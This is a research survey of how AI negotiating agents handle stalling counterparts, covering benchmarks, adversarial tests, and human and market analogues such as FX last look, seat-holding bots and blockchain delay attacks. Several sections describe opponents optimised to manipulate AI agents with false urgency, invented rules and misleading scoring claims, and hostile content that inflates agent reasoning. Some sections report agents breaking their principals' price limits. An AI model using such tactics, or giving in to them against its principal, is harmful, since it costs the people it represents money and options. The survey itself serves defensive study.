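Weak AI agents often keep haggling after a deal has become impossible, even when nobody is trying to delay them. Newer agents nearly always reach a deal when one is possible, but few experiments test whether they leave when no deal is possible. A determined opponent can still talk some of them into deals worse than leaving. No published experiment seems to have tested an agent against a staller while the alternative available to the person it represents was expiring, so the size of that risk has to be inferred from experiments that test only parts of the situation.

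### Haggling after the final price

Zhu and colleagues had AI agents negotiate over real products, such as a Toyota Camry, in simulated talks of at most 30 rounds. The buyer's agent had one of five budgets, the lowest of which was below the seller's cost. After each exchange, another model classified the buyer's response as accepting the deal, rejecting it or continuing to negotiate. The researchers defined a deadlock as a negotiation that reached the last round without an agreement or an explicit rejection.

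The nine models tested ranged from GPT-3.5 to o3 and DeepSeek-R1. Deadlock was most common when a weaker model was buying on a low budget, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was especially prone to it. At the lowest budget, the seller could not agree to a price the buyer could afford without losing money, so the buyer's only sensible move was to leave. But buyers often kept pressing for a lower price after the seller had named a final one.

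The instructions may explain part of this. They told the buyer's agent to get the lowest possible price and to reject anything over budget, but not when to stop asking. The agent also had no other seller to turn to, and its instructions set no penalty for delay. Asking for a thirtieth time would use only a little more computing and might get a lower price.

The same models sometimes failed in the opposite way, by agreeing too readily. Qwen2.5-7B agreed to a price above its budget in about 12 per cent of negotiations and GPT-3.5 in about 6 per cent, compared with less than 3 per cent for six of the other models. When budgets were generous, buyers tended to take the first price they could afford. A staller could also exploit these tendencies by eventually offering a bad price.

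Models that bargained better tended to have fewer problems. Across six of the nine models, bargaining ability had a correlation of −0.67 with a combined score for deadlock, overpaying and breaking price limits. All nine are now old, so the experiment shows how agents can fail but is weak evidence of how often today's agents do.

### Why newer agents take extra rounds

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine newer models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller bargained over a quantity of goods and a payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand would be. The instructions explained the payoffs and how much value each extra round would destroy. Liang and Xu compared the results with the solution bargaining theory gives for this game.

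The agents reached agreement 98.9 per cent of the time, but they took 2.98 rounds on average, against 1.25 in theory. Through this delay they lost between 21 and 34 per cent of the greatest possible joint gain, depending on how fast value shrank. Liang and Xu describe the shrinking as a stress test, not an estimate of what time costs a real business.

The strongest models took more rounds than the weakest, 3.25 against 2.75, but found better deals. Ignoring losses from delay, they captured 98.9 per cent of the possible gain, compared with 91.0 per cent for the weakest. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, and the strongest never did. Liang and Xu think the strongest models were searching for better deals by improving their proposals after each rejection.

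Searching makes sense with a sincere counterpart because its rejections reveal something about what it wants. A staller's rejections can look the same but don't bring a deal any closer. The habit that helps a capable agent find a good contract might therefore keep it talking to someone who will never sign one. Liang and Xu didn't test this, since both sides in their game wanted a deal.

The harm also depends on how long a round takes. In the car example, the £400 offer has about a 5% chance of disappearing each hour. If it is still open when the agent starts 1.73 unnecessary rounds, those rounds cost the buyer on average about 60p if each takes a minute, £33 if each takes an hour and £350 if each takes a day. Two programs can finish a round in seconds, but either can also wait a day to reply.

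Instructions can change how long agents talk. When Liang and Xu removed the cost of delay from the prompts, the negotiations lasted longer. The patience stated in the prompts also had a large effect on who got the better deal, accounting for 90 per cent of the variation that the experiment's design could explain. A principal may therefore be tempted to have her agent act more patient than she is. This could win better terms from a sincere seller, as in Rubinstein's model, but the agent would presumably also wait longer for a staller.

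### Knowing is not the same as acting

An agent that recognises a staller still has to act on that knowledge. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents act on a different kind of knowledge, the other side's priorities. Their agents negotiated a car purchase with ten terms, including the price, delivery date and warranty. In some negotiations, the buyer's agent, the seller's agent or both received a ranked list of what the other side cared about.

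The agents' written reasoning showed that they understood these lists early and accurately, but they didn't reliably use them to get better deals. When only the seller had a list, the seller did worse than with no list, and the buyer did better. The seller's agent mostly used what it knew to accommodate the buyer. Cosentino and colleagues also required agents to write down, before each offer, what they would give and what they would ask for in return. Individual offers then looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

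An agent could fail in the same way with a staller. It might note in its private reasoning that the seller is probably playing for time, then send a friendly reply and wait another day. This is only an inference, and it may not hold, because leaving is much simpler than trading off ten terms over several rounds, and the models in the study, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, are no longer recent.

### What tests of walking away measure

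Tests of negotiating agents often reward them for closing deals. *PieArena* (2026), for example, reports how reliably newer models close deals, along with their deception, numerical accuracy and compliance with instructions. An agent that never walks away could score well on closing deals and still be easy to stall.

The TERMS-Bench benchmark tests more directly whether agents know when to leave. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put 13 models through 1,800 negotiations each, each over a single price, against a program whose limits and rules the researchers knew but the agent didn't. In some negotiations, the seller's minimum was higher than the buyer's maximum, so no deal could benefit both. The program never accepts a price beyond its own limit, so any agreement in these cases means the agent broke its principal's limit.

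Zhang and colleagues report the share of these impossible cases that end in agreement, where lower is better. They report agreement in the feasible cases separately, because an agent that rejected every deal would score perfectly on the impossible ones. The leading models closed nearly all the feasible deals and differed more in how much they gained from them.

The impossible cases resemble a meeting with a blocker, since the counterpart will never accept anything the agent can afford. However, the main score doesn't depend on how long the agent takes to leave. An agent that gives up after two rounds gets the same score as one that haggles for ten until the session runs out, because neither has made a bad deal. If each round took an hour, the car buyer would lose an average of £38 with the first agent and £157 with the second.

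TERMS-Bench also includes an adversarial counterpart, which bargains hard and sends messages meant to pressure the agent. But leaving is always worth zero, so the agent has no better offer to lose while it resists. The benchmark would be much more informative about stalling if it counted the rounds before the agent leaves an impossible negotiation and gave the agent an alternative that can disappear.

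### A counterpart that demands the forbidden

A counterpart can also block progress by insisting on something the agent isn't allowed to do. Nakatsu and Wang (2026), in *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*, simulated this with a team of AI sales agents trying to get a meeting with a research executive at a crypto fund. A program used fixed rules to decide what the executive would accept, and a language model only worded the replies.

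In all 15 runs of the scenario, the executive demanded by the third message that the agents deal with a link to a confidentiality agreement. The agents weren't allowed to follow such links, so they didn't comply and the talks got stuck. In five runs, only language models steered the agents, and they never got the meeting. In another five, software detected the deadlock, erased the agents' record of the conversation and sent a fixed message, and the agents got the meeting every time.

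The difference between 0 out of 5 and 5 out of 5 is weak evidence that language models can't escape. The researchers ended the unsuccessful runs as soon as the software detected the deadlock, so those agents had no further chance to try. The rules for getting a meeting were also known in advance, and Nakatsu and Wang wrote the recovery message to satisfy them. They are open about this and published the rules. They also have a commercial interest, since the agents were selling the services of OrbLabs, a company Nakatsu works for.

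In the remaining five runs, a language model wrote the recovery message. The software rejected all five attempts and sent the fixed message instead, although a reviewing model had approved four of them. Those attempts might still have worked, because the software's check was stricter than the executive's own rules. The language model also hadn't been told about one of the requirements.

In a simpler scenario from the same experiment, closer to ordinary stalling, a suitable sales pitch could get the meeting at any time. Without special guidance, the agents sent four polite messages in each of five runs, and none of the 20 messages met the executive's condition. With written principles and a model directing their strategy, the agents succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, always with the first message.

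In every unsuccessful run, a fixed rule in the software ended the conversation. The agents' task was always to write the next message, so the experiment can't show whether they would have left by themselves. The recovery message would be useless against a blocker, who has no condition to satisfy, but the software that detects the deadlock could limit the delay simply by telling an agent to leave.

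### Opponents that search for weaknesses

People who write test opponents by hand may miss the tactics that work best. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) automated the search. Their program tried many sets of instructions for an AI opponent, selected them only by how much profit the opponent made against a particular target model, and varied the best ones again.

In one game, two sides had at most ten turns to divide 100 points. If they agreed, each side had 30 points deducted from its share, so an even split gave each a gain of 20. Either side could leave and get zero. Before the search, the opponent gained an average of 20 to 22 points against each of six models. After the search, it gained 39 against GPT-5.2 and 65 against GPT-OSS-120B. The two sides' gains from a deal add up to 40, so when the opponent gains 65, its target loses 25 points that it could have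 kept by leaving.

| Target model | Opponent's average gain | Target's average gain |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.00 | −25.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64.45 | −24.45 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 57.85 | −17.85 |
| GLM-4.6 | 55.25 | −15.25 |
| Kimi-K2 | 42.40 | −2.40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.10 | −13.10 |

These averages also show how often the targets left, because the two sides' gains add up to 40 points when they agree and to zero when they don't. For the first five models in the table, the averages add up to exactly 40, so these models made a deal every time. For GPT-5.2, they add up to 26. If both averages come from the same 20 negotiations, 13 ended in a deal and 7 didn't. GPT-5.2 was the only target that ever avoided a deal, but it lost about 20 points on average when it agreed.

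The most successful opponents used false urgency, invented rules and misleading explanations of the scoring. Some claimed that long haggling would count against the agent. These tactics hurry the target instead of stalling it, but the opponents gained nothing from delay, so they had no reason to look for ways to cause it. Rewarding them for each extra turn might have produced very different tactics.

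Wang and colleagues also found a partial defence. They had each target model turn its worst negotiations into a short list of rules, then added the list to that model's instructions. All six models then made a positive average gain against the same opponent. In early tests with newly optimised opponents, most of the protected agents still did well, but some needed more rounds of rule-writing.

In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues at Microsoft got much more reassuring results for strong models. They used 2,500 Wikipedia articles to generate about 30,000 bargaining strategies, many of them absurd. In one, a buyer of coffee beans says that its payment software is mathematically unable to go above $3. The seller had five turns and could walk away. GPT-5 accepted a deal worse than walking away in 0.5 per cent of negotiations, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2 per cent,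 and the much smaller Qwen3-4B in 17.1 per cent.

The two studies' results probably differ largely because of how they chose their tactics. The 0.5 per cent figure is an average over a huge range of strategies, most of which failed against GPT-5, whereas Wang and colleagues kept only what worked best against each target. A person whose agent meets ordinary strangers is in a situation closer to the Microsoft experiment. A business that negotiates with thousands of copies of the same agent could practise on them, and would be more like the optimised opponent.

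Neither experiment lasted long enough to show whether an agent that resists five or ten turns of pressure would also resist a hundred, or would become more likely to give in as the talks went on.

### Keeping an agent busy

Hostile content can slow an agent down without any bargaining. In *OTora*, Li, Mu and colleagues (2026) tested content designed to make agents reason unnecessarily while shopping, handling email or operating a computer. The agents produced up to ten times as much reasoning and took more than ten times as long. They still completed their tasks almost as accurately as before, so a principal who checked only the results would find nothing wrong.

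Li and colleagues discuss limits on reasoning, filters for irrelevant material, and monitoring while the agent works. None fully solves the problem, especially when the slowdown is gradual. A strict limit on reasoning can also stop an agent from finishing a genuinely difficult task.

Groups of agents can also keep each other busy. Huang and colleagues describe earlier work in which a single malicious message spread through more than 100 agents, circulating for over twelve minutes and using more than 100 calls to the underlying models.

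For the car buyer, this kind of attack matters less than slow replies. If it stretches a one-minute task to ten minutes, she loses about £3 on average from the risk to her £400 offer. The danger is greater when offers last only seconds, or when her agent has a fixed computing budget. Hostile content from the first seller could use up that budget and leave the agent unable to return to the second seller.

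### The missing experiment

None of the experiments above tests the complete attack, because none combines a counterpart that benefits from delay, an alternative that can expire, and a measure of what the principal loses.

| Experiment | Counterpart | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Ordinary seller | None |
| Liang and Xu | Sincere, but each round destroys value | None that can expire |
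| Zhang and colleagues | Program that sometimes cannot agree | Fixed at zero |
| Nakatsu and Wang | Program that blocks progress | None |
| Wang and colleagues | Optimised for profit, not delay | Fixed at zero |
| Huang and colleagues | Buyer with an unusual strategy | Keeping the goods, at a fixed value |

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, the study with the adversarial blocker, would test stalling fairly well if the honest parties' payoff without a deal shrank while they talked.

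A fuller experiment could use the car example, with an AI agent negotiating for the buyer. The session would run on a simulated clock, so a day's delay would take only seconds, and every message would show the agent the current time. Before the talks begin, the researchers would randomly choose when the second offer will disappear. They would use the same set of random times for every type of counterpart to make the results easier to compare.

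The first seller would come in four versions:

- A prompt seller wants a deal and answers within minutes.
- A slow seller also wants a deal, but takes hours to answer.
- A blocker keeps the same hours as the slow seller and never agrees.
- An opportunist also keeps those hours, and agrees only once the second offer has gone, at a price that saves the buyer just £100.

The slow seller is an essential comparison. If agents lost the second offer as often with him as with the blocker, they would be prone to waiting too long in general rather than especially easy to deceive. If an agent left both at the same hour, that would also show it couldn't tell them apart.

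The researchers would measure the buyer's loss against the £400 she could have had at the start. A buyer who ends with nothing loses £400, and one who takes the opportunist's late deal loses £300. If the prompt seller gives her the full £600, she gains £200. The researchers should also record when the agent leaves, whether it then tries the second seller, and what it tells the buyer about the delay.

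These extra records would help explain the losses. If agents leave the blocker after seven hours, the loss formula predicts an average loss of £118. A measured loss of £200 would mean the buyer lost the other £82 for another reason, such as agents leaving the first seller and never going back to the second.

Tests should vary several conditions, because a result from one arrangement may not apply to another. Some agents could accept the second offer at any time, while others would have to end the first session before accepting it. Some would know when the offer expires, some would have a written rule for leaving, and some would have a hard time limit.

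Five runs per group would be far too few. If 30 per cent of buyers lost the second offer under one condition and 40 per cent under another, researchers would need about 350 negotiations per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Testing four sellers against agents with and without an exit rule makes eight groups, or 2,800 negotiations for each model. This is feasible, since Liang and Xu ran nearly 10,000.

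A hand-written staller might be unconvincing, so agents' success against it could give false reassurance. Researchers could produce a stronger one with the method Wang and colleagues used, by rewarding the opponent for each hour of delay or for making the agent lose its alternative offer. They could publish how much damage it did without publishing the messages that worked.

A later test could use real goods, as Anthropic did in Project Deal. The organisers could warn participants that some counterparts might be insincere, then place a few stallers in the market and compensate anyone who lost an offer. With people trading real belongings during ordinary working hours, the organisers could also measure how long alternatives normally last, which they would have to assume in a simulation.

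## Where has stalling already cost people their alternatives?

The clearest case is an experiment in which people, rather than AI agents, kept others talking while an alternative lost its value. Outside the laboratory, some currency dealers, ticket bots and blockchain traders gain by making others wait. They mostly do this without conversation, so these cases are better evidence of how delay harms people than of how a staller keeps an agent talking.

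### Talking to avoid a deal

In *False Negotiations*, Glozman, Barak-Corren and Yaniv (2013) had 38 students negotiate in pairs, with one student representing a high-tech company and the other a government agency. The company wanted a permit to expand a factory, a $400 million grant and freedom to hire workers from outside the area. Each pair had a week to hold three 20-minute sessions by instant message, and could also exchange emails.

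In ten pairs, both sides had good reason to agree. In the other nine, the researchers privately told the company's negotiator that the official in charge would soon retire and that the successor would offer better terms. This "false negotiator" did best if the third session ended without a deal. But the company got nothing if the agency gave up and awarded the permit to a competitor, so its negotiator had to keep the agency talking, without any suggestions from the researchers on how to do it.

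That competitor was the agency's alternative. It was worth 60 points at the start and lost a point a minute. If the sessions ran out without a deal, the agency got nothing.

Nine of the ten sincere pairs reached agreement, compared with two of the nine that included a false negotiator. Two agencies facing false negotiators broke off the talks and took what remained of their alternative. The other five kept talking until they had nothing, though they could have kept about 40 points by leaving after the first session. Staying was still reasonable for an agency that assumed the company was sincere, because a deal was usually worth more than the alternative and sincere companies nearly always agreed.

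The false negotiators obstructed the talks while sounding helpful:

| Average for the company's negotiator | False | Sincere |
|---|---:|---:|
| Time to reply | 33 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Time before the first concrete offer | 27 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Messages about the actual terms | 8.0 | 16.6 |
| Mentions of outside constraints | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Statements promising cooperation | 5.4 | 2.2 |

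Most of the constraints were invented, such as shareholders who had to approve the plan. Four of the nine false negotiators also chose to pose in the second session as a representative with no power to sign, which none of the sincere negotiators did. When the agency asked for extra contact, the false negotiators always agreed to email and never to live chat.

Despite the slower replies, the false talks weren't significantly longer. The sessions averaged 51 minutes out of a possible 60. A false negotiator only needed to use up the time already set aside for the talks.

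The agencies mostly failed to notice when their partner didn't want an agreement. Asked on a five-point scale how much their partner wanted no agreement, those who had faced a false negotiator answered 2.2 on average, and the others 2.0. The agencies did rate false negotiators worse than other partners on all 14 scales of attitude and feeling, including as more frustrating and less professional.

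The sizes of these differences are very uncertain because there were only 19 pairs. The researchers assigned the false negotiators their motive, so the experiment can't show how common such people are. But it had most of what the tests of AI agents lack: a counterpart who secretly gained from delay, and an alternative that shrank while the two sides talked. The students stalled only through typed messages, which a language model could also write.

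### The currency dealer's last look

Currency dealers make clients wait only a fraction of a second, but often on trades worth millions. A dealer's software streams prices to many clients at once. When a client's software sends a request to trade at one of these prices, the dealer may take a *last look*, a short period in which it can accept or reject the request. The client can't safely send the same order elsewhere in the meantime, because both dealers might accept it. If the dealer rejects the order, other dealers' prices may have got worse by then.

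Dealers have a good reason to check trade requests before accepting them. Most currency trading happens outside any central exchange, so a fast trader can see the price move in one place and trade on a dealer's outdated quote in another. *Foreign Exchange Markets with Last Look* (2018) describes last look as protection against this.

But a dealer can also use the time to see which way the price goes. Suppose a client asks to buy €1 million at $1.1000 per euro. If the price rises to $1.1002 during the wait, the dealer rejects the request and the client pays $200 more elsewhere. If it falls to $1.0998, the dealer accepts and the client pays $200 more than the new market price. The dealer therefore has an option at the client's expense. A symmetric rule reduces this advantage by requiring the dealer to also reject trades when the price has moved too far in its favour.

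The trading venue LMAX measured these waits in *TCA and fair execution. The metrics that the FX industry must use* (2017), using a year of orders sent to six dealers with last look and to LMAX itself. It had to infer how much of each delay was deliberate. One bank returned errors in 2 to 3 milliseconds but took at least 81 to answer other orders, so LMAX concluded that the bank was holding those orders for about 80. The bank raised the hold to 110 milliseconds on 22 June 2016, the day before Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union, and kept it there for the rest of the year.

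Three of the six dealers held most orders for roughly 100 milliseconds during at least part of 2016. The other three usually held them for less than 10. None of the six took longer to reject an order than to accept it, though traders often assume that dealers do.

LMAX estimated in its announcement of the results, *White Paper Offers New Blueprint for TCA in Global FX Market*, that when a dealer holds an order for 100 milliseconds and then rejects it, the client loses $25 per million traded, or 0.0025 per cent. About 60 per cent of that cost arises in the first 10 milliseconds, so a 10-millisecond hold would still cost the client about $15 per million. LMAX has an interest in a high estimate because it competes with these dealers by offering quotes that nobody can withdraw.

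Norges Bank Investment Management, a large client that runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, reached a milder conclusion after examining its own trades. *The Role of Last Look in Foreign Exchange Markets* (2015) reports that last look could bring narrower gaps between buying and selling prices, and larger quotes, without disproportionate costs from rejected trades on average. However, rejection rates differed a lot between dealers and generally didn't depend on trade size or how much prices were moving, which suggested to the fund that managing risk was not a major reason for the rejections.

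The fund also worried that a dealer who rejects an order learns for free what the client wants to buy or sell, and may quote a worse price when the client tries again. The fund tracks each dealer's rejections and the price movements that follow them, and chooses dealers order by order. Smaller clients may not be able to watch their dealers so closely, so their average costs could be higher than the fund's.

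Barclays agreed in 2015 to pay a $150 million penalty to New York's financial regulator over its use of last look, as the BBC reported in *Barclays pays extra $150m penalty for forex misconduct* (2015). The regulator accepted that last look can be a legitimate defence against outdated quotes. But the law firm Steptoe, in *NYDFS Cracks Down on Last Look*, quotes its finding that Barclays used the practice "as a general filter" against orders it expected to be unprofitable, based on price movements during the hold. Barclays had also failed to tell clients why it was rejecting their orders. The bank switched to a symmetric rule in autumn 2014 but forgot to update one trading platform, and 7 per cent of its trading volume stayed under the one-sided rule until August 2015, according to London South East's *Barclays Pays USD150 Million Over Foreign Exchange Trading Probe*.

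The FX Global Code, a voluntary set of standards for currency trading, now limits last look to checking that a request is valid and its price is still current. Under Principle 17, dealers shouldn't use last look to gather information when they don't intend to accept the trade. The *Execution Principles Working Group Report on Last Look* (2021), guidance from the committee that maintains the Code, treats any delay beyond the time needed for these checks as contrary to the principle. It also asks dealers to disclose their shortest and longest waiting times. Britain's financial regulator agrees that extra delay is inconsistent with the Code, according to The Full FX's *FCA Backs No Additional Hold Time for FX Last Look*.

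Holding times seem to have fallen. *Dynamic slippage control and rejection feedback in spot FX market making* (2026) describes immediate decisions as current institutional practice. The guidance may have contributed, although competition and pressure from regulators could also explain the change. A dealer that decides immediately can still reject the trade, but it can no longer wait to see how the price moves first.

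Last look resembles the opportunist's strategy in the proposed car experiment. The opportunist is willing to deal but gains by waiting until the other side's position gets worse. The remedy for last look may not transfer easily to car sales. A computer checks a price so quickly that a client can recognise a delay of 100 milliseconds as unnecessary, but an honest car seller may need two days to find the service records, and no one can say in advance how long is too long.

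### Reserving seats without buying them

Sellers can lose their alternatives too. Online shops and airlines often hold items for customers who haven't paid yet. An attacker can repeatedly reserve stock without intending to buy it, leaving none for real customers. OWASP's catalogue of automated threats to websites lists this attack as *OAT-021 Denial of Inventory*.

*When Features Gets Exploited*, by Chiapponi, Fontana and colleagues, describes attacks on airline booking sites run by Amadeus, the technology company where they work. These sites hold a chosen seat for 30 minutes to several hours before requiring payment. In May 2022, attackers made a series of six-person bookings on one flight, sending a new request as soon as each hold expired.

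Amadeus limited bookings to four people, so the attackers switched to groups of four. Amadeus then blocked requests whose browser and device details matched the attackers'. On average, the attackers changed these details within 5.3 hours of each new block. The attack continued until two days before departure.

If a hold lasts 30 minutes, an attacker needs 48 requests a day to keep one group of seats off sale. Holding 24 seats takes 192 requests a day in groups of six and 288 in groups of four. Amadeus's smaller limit would therefore have increased the attacker's work by half. That would matter to someone typing in names but hardly at all to a program, which helps explain why the limit did so little.

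Chiapponi and colleagues list several possible motives but don't give a figure for the airline's lost sales. A competitor may want to send customers elsewhere, while a reseller may want to create a shortage and charge more. Some attackers hold cheap seats, hoping the airline will cut its fares before they buy. Others want a better seat for themselves. In December 2024, Amadeus found someone apparently making reservations by hand, using the same few passenger names in different orders and occasionally misspelling them.

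Attackers have since started with smaller groups, which look more like ordinary bookings. Chiapponi and colleagues recommend limiting how often a customer can use such features, adding checks for bots, and reserving long holds for trusted customers, such as verified loyalty scheme members. These measures also make booking less convenient for honest travellers, who need time to find a passport or consult their families.

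Chiapponi and colleagues also suggest turning the delay against the attacker. An airline could redirect a suspected bot to a decoy copy of its website, where the bot would keep reserving seats that don't exist. Customers could still buy the real seats, and the attacker would have less reason to change the bot's disguise. They call the approach promising but don't report a trial against seat-holding bots. The industrial decoys in *StallGrid* did keep visitors connected, but fooling a program into repeating a booking is much easier than holding a person's attention. Neither kind of decoy is good evidence that software could keep a suspicious human negotiator talking.

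In the seat attacks, the principal is the airline, and the alternatives it loses are its other customers. The attacker doesn't need to be persuasive because no negotiation takes place.

### Money locked in a swap

On a blockchain, a trade can stall even when neither side can steal from the other. Suppose Alice and Bob have coins on different blockchains, each worth £10,000, and want to exchange them without trusting each other or a third party. They can use an *atomic swap*, which in its usual form works like this:

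1. Alice chooses a secret code and locks her coins so that Bob can take them only by using it. If he hasn't done so after 48 hours, she can take them back.
2. Bob locks his coins so that Alice can take them with the same code. If she doesn't, he can take them back after 24 hours.
3. Alice takes Bob's coins, which makes the code public.
4. Bob uses the code to take Alice's coins.

The blockchains enforce the 24-hour and 48-hour limits, called *timelocks*, and neither trader can extend them. Alice's timelock has to be longer so that Bob still has time to collect her coins if she reveals the code at the last moment.

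Once Bob has locked his coins, Alice can wait almost 24 hours and complete the swap only if his coins have risen in value compared with hers. This is known as the *free option* problem. Bob can also harm Alice by never locking his coins, which leaves hers stuck for 48 hours. Xue and Herlihy (2021), in *Hedging Against Sore Loser Attacks in Cross-Chain Transactions*, use the term *sore loser attack* for quitting partway through a trade and leaving the other side's assets locked up.

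The timelock returns Bob's coins, but during those 24 hours he can't accept a better trade from someone else or sell the coins if their price falls.

Traders can put a price on this wait. Suppose Bob's coins are equally likely to gain or lose 3 per cent against Alice's before his timelock expires. Alice completes the swap if they gain, making £300, and quits if they fall, losing nothing. Her option to wait before deciding is therefore worth £150 on average, at Bob's expense.

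If Alice has to pay Bob a *premium* of £100 for quitting, she still quits when his coins fall, but his average loss drops from £150 to £100. With a premium of £300, quitting costs her as much as going ahead, so the option is worth nothing. The premium needs to be large enough to cover the price movements likely during the wait. In standard models, the typical size of these movements grows with the square root of time, so a 6-hour lock would need about half the premium of a 24-hour one.

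Xue and Herlihy designed swaps that include such premiums. They conclude that protocols can't eliminate the problem but can make it arbitrarily small. Traders have to lock up the premiums too, so whoever does this first can still end up waiting, though with less money at stake.

This protection makes honest trades more cumbersome. Both traders need some coins on the other blockchain before they start, and the swap takes six transactions instead of four, according to *4-Swap* (2025), which proposes a method that needs only four.

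A swap meets three of the four conditions for a stalling attack. The locked coins make it exclusive, better trades can disappear, and the other side loses little by waiting. It doesn't meet the fourth, the absence of a hard time limit, because the timelock sets one, but Bob can lose £150 on average before it expires. Unlike an AI agent, Bob doesn't have to decide whether to believe another promise once the time is up.

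### Attackers who take turns

A limit on each delay doesn't necessarily limit the total delay. This is a problem for *rollups*, systems that process transactions outside a main blockchain and then report the results to it. Users can't move their money back to the main blockchain until the rollup's results are final. During this wait, participants called validators can challenge a result they think is false. Each validator puts down a deposit, called a stake, and forfeits it after losing a challenge.

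In a delay attack, the attacker gives up stakes just to postpone the final result. Offchain Labs' *Solutions to Delay Attacks on Rollups* explains how this could affect Arbitrum, the rollup the company develops. Under the original 2018 design, an attacker could keep submitting false results forever, losing one stake each time.

A later version, which Arbitrum adopted in 2020, guaranteed that an honest validator would eventually win, but a group of attackers could still make it wait. One would support a false result while the others challenged it one after another, each taking as long as the rules allowed before losing on purpose. In the worst case, the honest validator would get a turn only after all of them had finished. With N stakes, the attackers could cause a delay of about N challenge periods. If each period lasted a week, ten stakes would delay withdrawals by about ten weeks.

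Offchain Labs responded by temporarily allowing only approved parties to act as validators. It also designed a new version in which one honest validator can take on every attacker at once, so attackers could cause only one challenge period of delay, however many stakes they were willing to lose. This analysis covers what attackers could do, not recorded losses, but negotiating agents could have the same weakness.

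Suppose the car buyer's agent talks to one seller at a time and leaves each after seven hours without a binding offer. A dealer who controls ten seemingly independent sellers could have them approach her agent one after another. The agent would follow its rule every time and still spend 70 hours talking, and her average loss on the £400 offer would rise from £118 to £388. Setting one time limit for the whole search, rather than one per seller, would prevent this.

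## Can an agent tell a staller from a slow but honest counterpart?

An agent can't reliably recognise a staller by how slowly it concedes, because many honest negotiators also wait until near the end to concede. The agent can estimate the chance that a counterpart is honest, but the estimate depends heavily on the agent's assumptions about how honest negotiators behave. Some negotiation rules help more, because they make a party give something up each time it refuses to concede.

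### Honest negotiators also hold still

Negotiating programs often follow a concession schedule, a formula that sets each offer according to how much time has passed. Sierra, Faratin and Jennings, in *A Service-Oriented Negotiation Model between Autonomous Agents*, gave the classic version, with an example from British Telecom in which departments and outside suppliers negotiate over services. By time t, an agent has made this share of the largest concession it is willing to make:

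κ + (1 − κ)(t/T)^(1/β)

Here T is the agent's private deadline, κ is the share it concedes in its first offer, and β sets the pace of its concessions. If β is 1, the agent concedes steadily. If β is above 1, it makes most of its concessions early. If β is below 1, it concedes little until the deadline is close and then moves quickly to its limit, which negotiation researchers call *Boulware* behavior.

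In the car example, suppose the first seller is honest and has 24 hours. He starts by offering no saving, so κ is 0, and is willing to offer a saving of up to £1,000.

| Saving the seller offers after | 6 hours | 12 hours | 18 hours | 22 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Early conceder (β = 5) | £758 | £871 | £944 | £983 | £1,000 |
| Steady conceder (β = 1) | £250 | £500 | £750 | £917 | £1,000 |
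| Late conceder (β = 0.2) | £1 | £31 | £237 | £647 | £1,000 |

The late conceder takes about 20 hours to match the buyer's £400 alternative, and for the first 12 hours he looks almost the same as a staller who offers nothing. He may still be negotiating well, because in Sandholm and Vulkan's model, waiting until the deadline is the only rational strategy for both sides.

Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, show that early concessions can mislead. Their program negotiates for freight brokers, who hire haulage firms, and they tested it in simulated talks of up to ten rounds. One type of haulier, the "Deadline Exploiter", conceded along the same curve as the late conceder in the table. Halfway through the session, its formula gives only 3 per cent of its full concession, compared with 12.5 per cent for another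 type, the "Hardliner". Yet the program reached a deal with the Deadline Exploiter every time, after 8.6 rounds on average in one set of tests. It did so less than 5 per cent of the time with the Hardliner, who walked out if the broker hadn't raised its offer far enough by round eight. A broker that left whichever type had conceded least by halfway would therefore have left the one that went on to agree.

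An honest seller may also be slow because he is talking to many buyers. In another of Sierra and colleagues' formulas, the time an agent allows itself grows with the number of counterparts it is talking to. A seller with ten customers gives himself ten times as long as a seller with one, if the conversations are equally long.

Other honest agents match each concession the other side makes with a similar one. If the buyer's agent stops conceding to test such a seller, the seller stops too and looks like a staller. Sierra and colleagues point out that without a time limit, two imitators might negotiate forever. Under their rule, an agent can only accept an offer or counter it. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, also allow an agent to reject an offer once its own deadline has passed.

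### What an hour without a deal reveals

Suppose 80 per cent of the sellers the agent meets are honest, so the odds of honesty start at 4 to 1. An honest seller agrees at a rate of 0.2 per hour, which makes the average wait five hours, and a staller never agrees. After t hours, a share e^(−0.2t) of honest sellers would still not have agreed, compared with all the stallers. If there is still no deal, the odds of honesty are therefore

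4 × e^(−0.2t)

The odds that the counterpart is honest fall to 2.2 to 1 after 3 hours and are even after about 6.9 hours. After 24 hours, they are about 30 to 1 against. Friendly messages don't change these odds if a staller would have sent the same ones.

The result is sensitive to both assumptions. If 95 per cent of sellers are honest, the odds take 14.7 hours to become even. If 80 per cent are honest but they agree at half the rate, it takes 13.9 hours.

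The type of honest seller matters even more. Suppose half of the honest sellers are late conceders who never agree before hour 20. Until then, the odds that the seller is honest are 2 + 2e^(−0.2t) to 1, so they never fall below 2 to 1. The agent could wait most of a day, and the delay still wouldn't give it good reason to suspect the seller.

Better data on honest behaviour would help an agent recognise stalling. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared how people and four language models time their concessions, and found that the models used a limited variety of strategies. An agent that knows which model it is dealing with might therefore have a clearer idea of that model's normal pace.

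The calculation also works only if the agent considers stalling possible. The method in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) assumes by default that an opponent aims for less as time passes, although users can change this. An agent that kept the default might mistake a staller's refusals for strong preferences.

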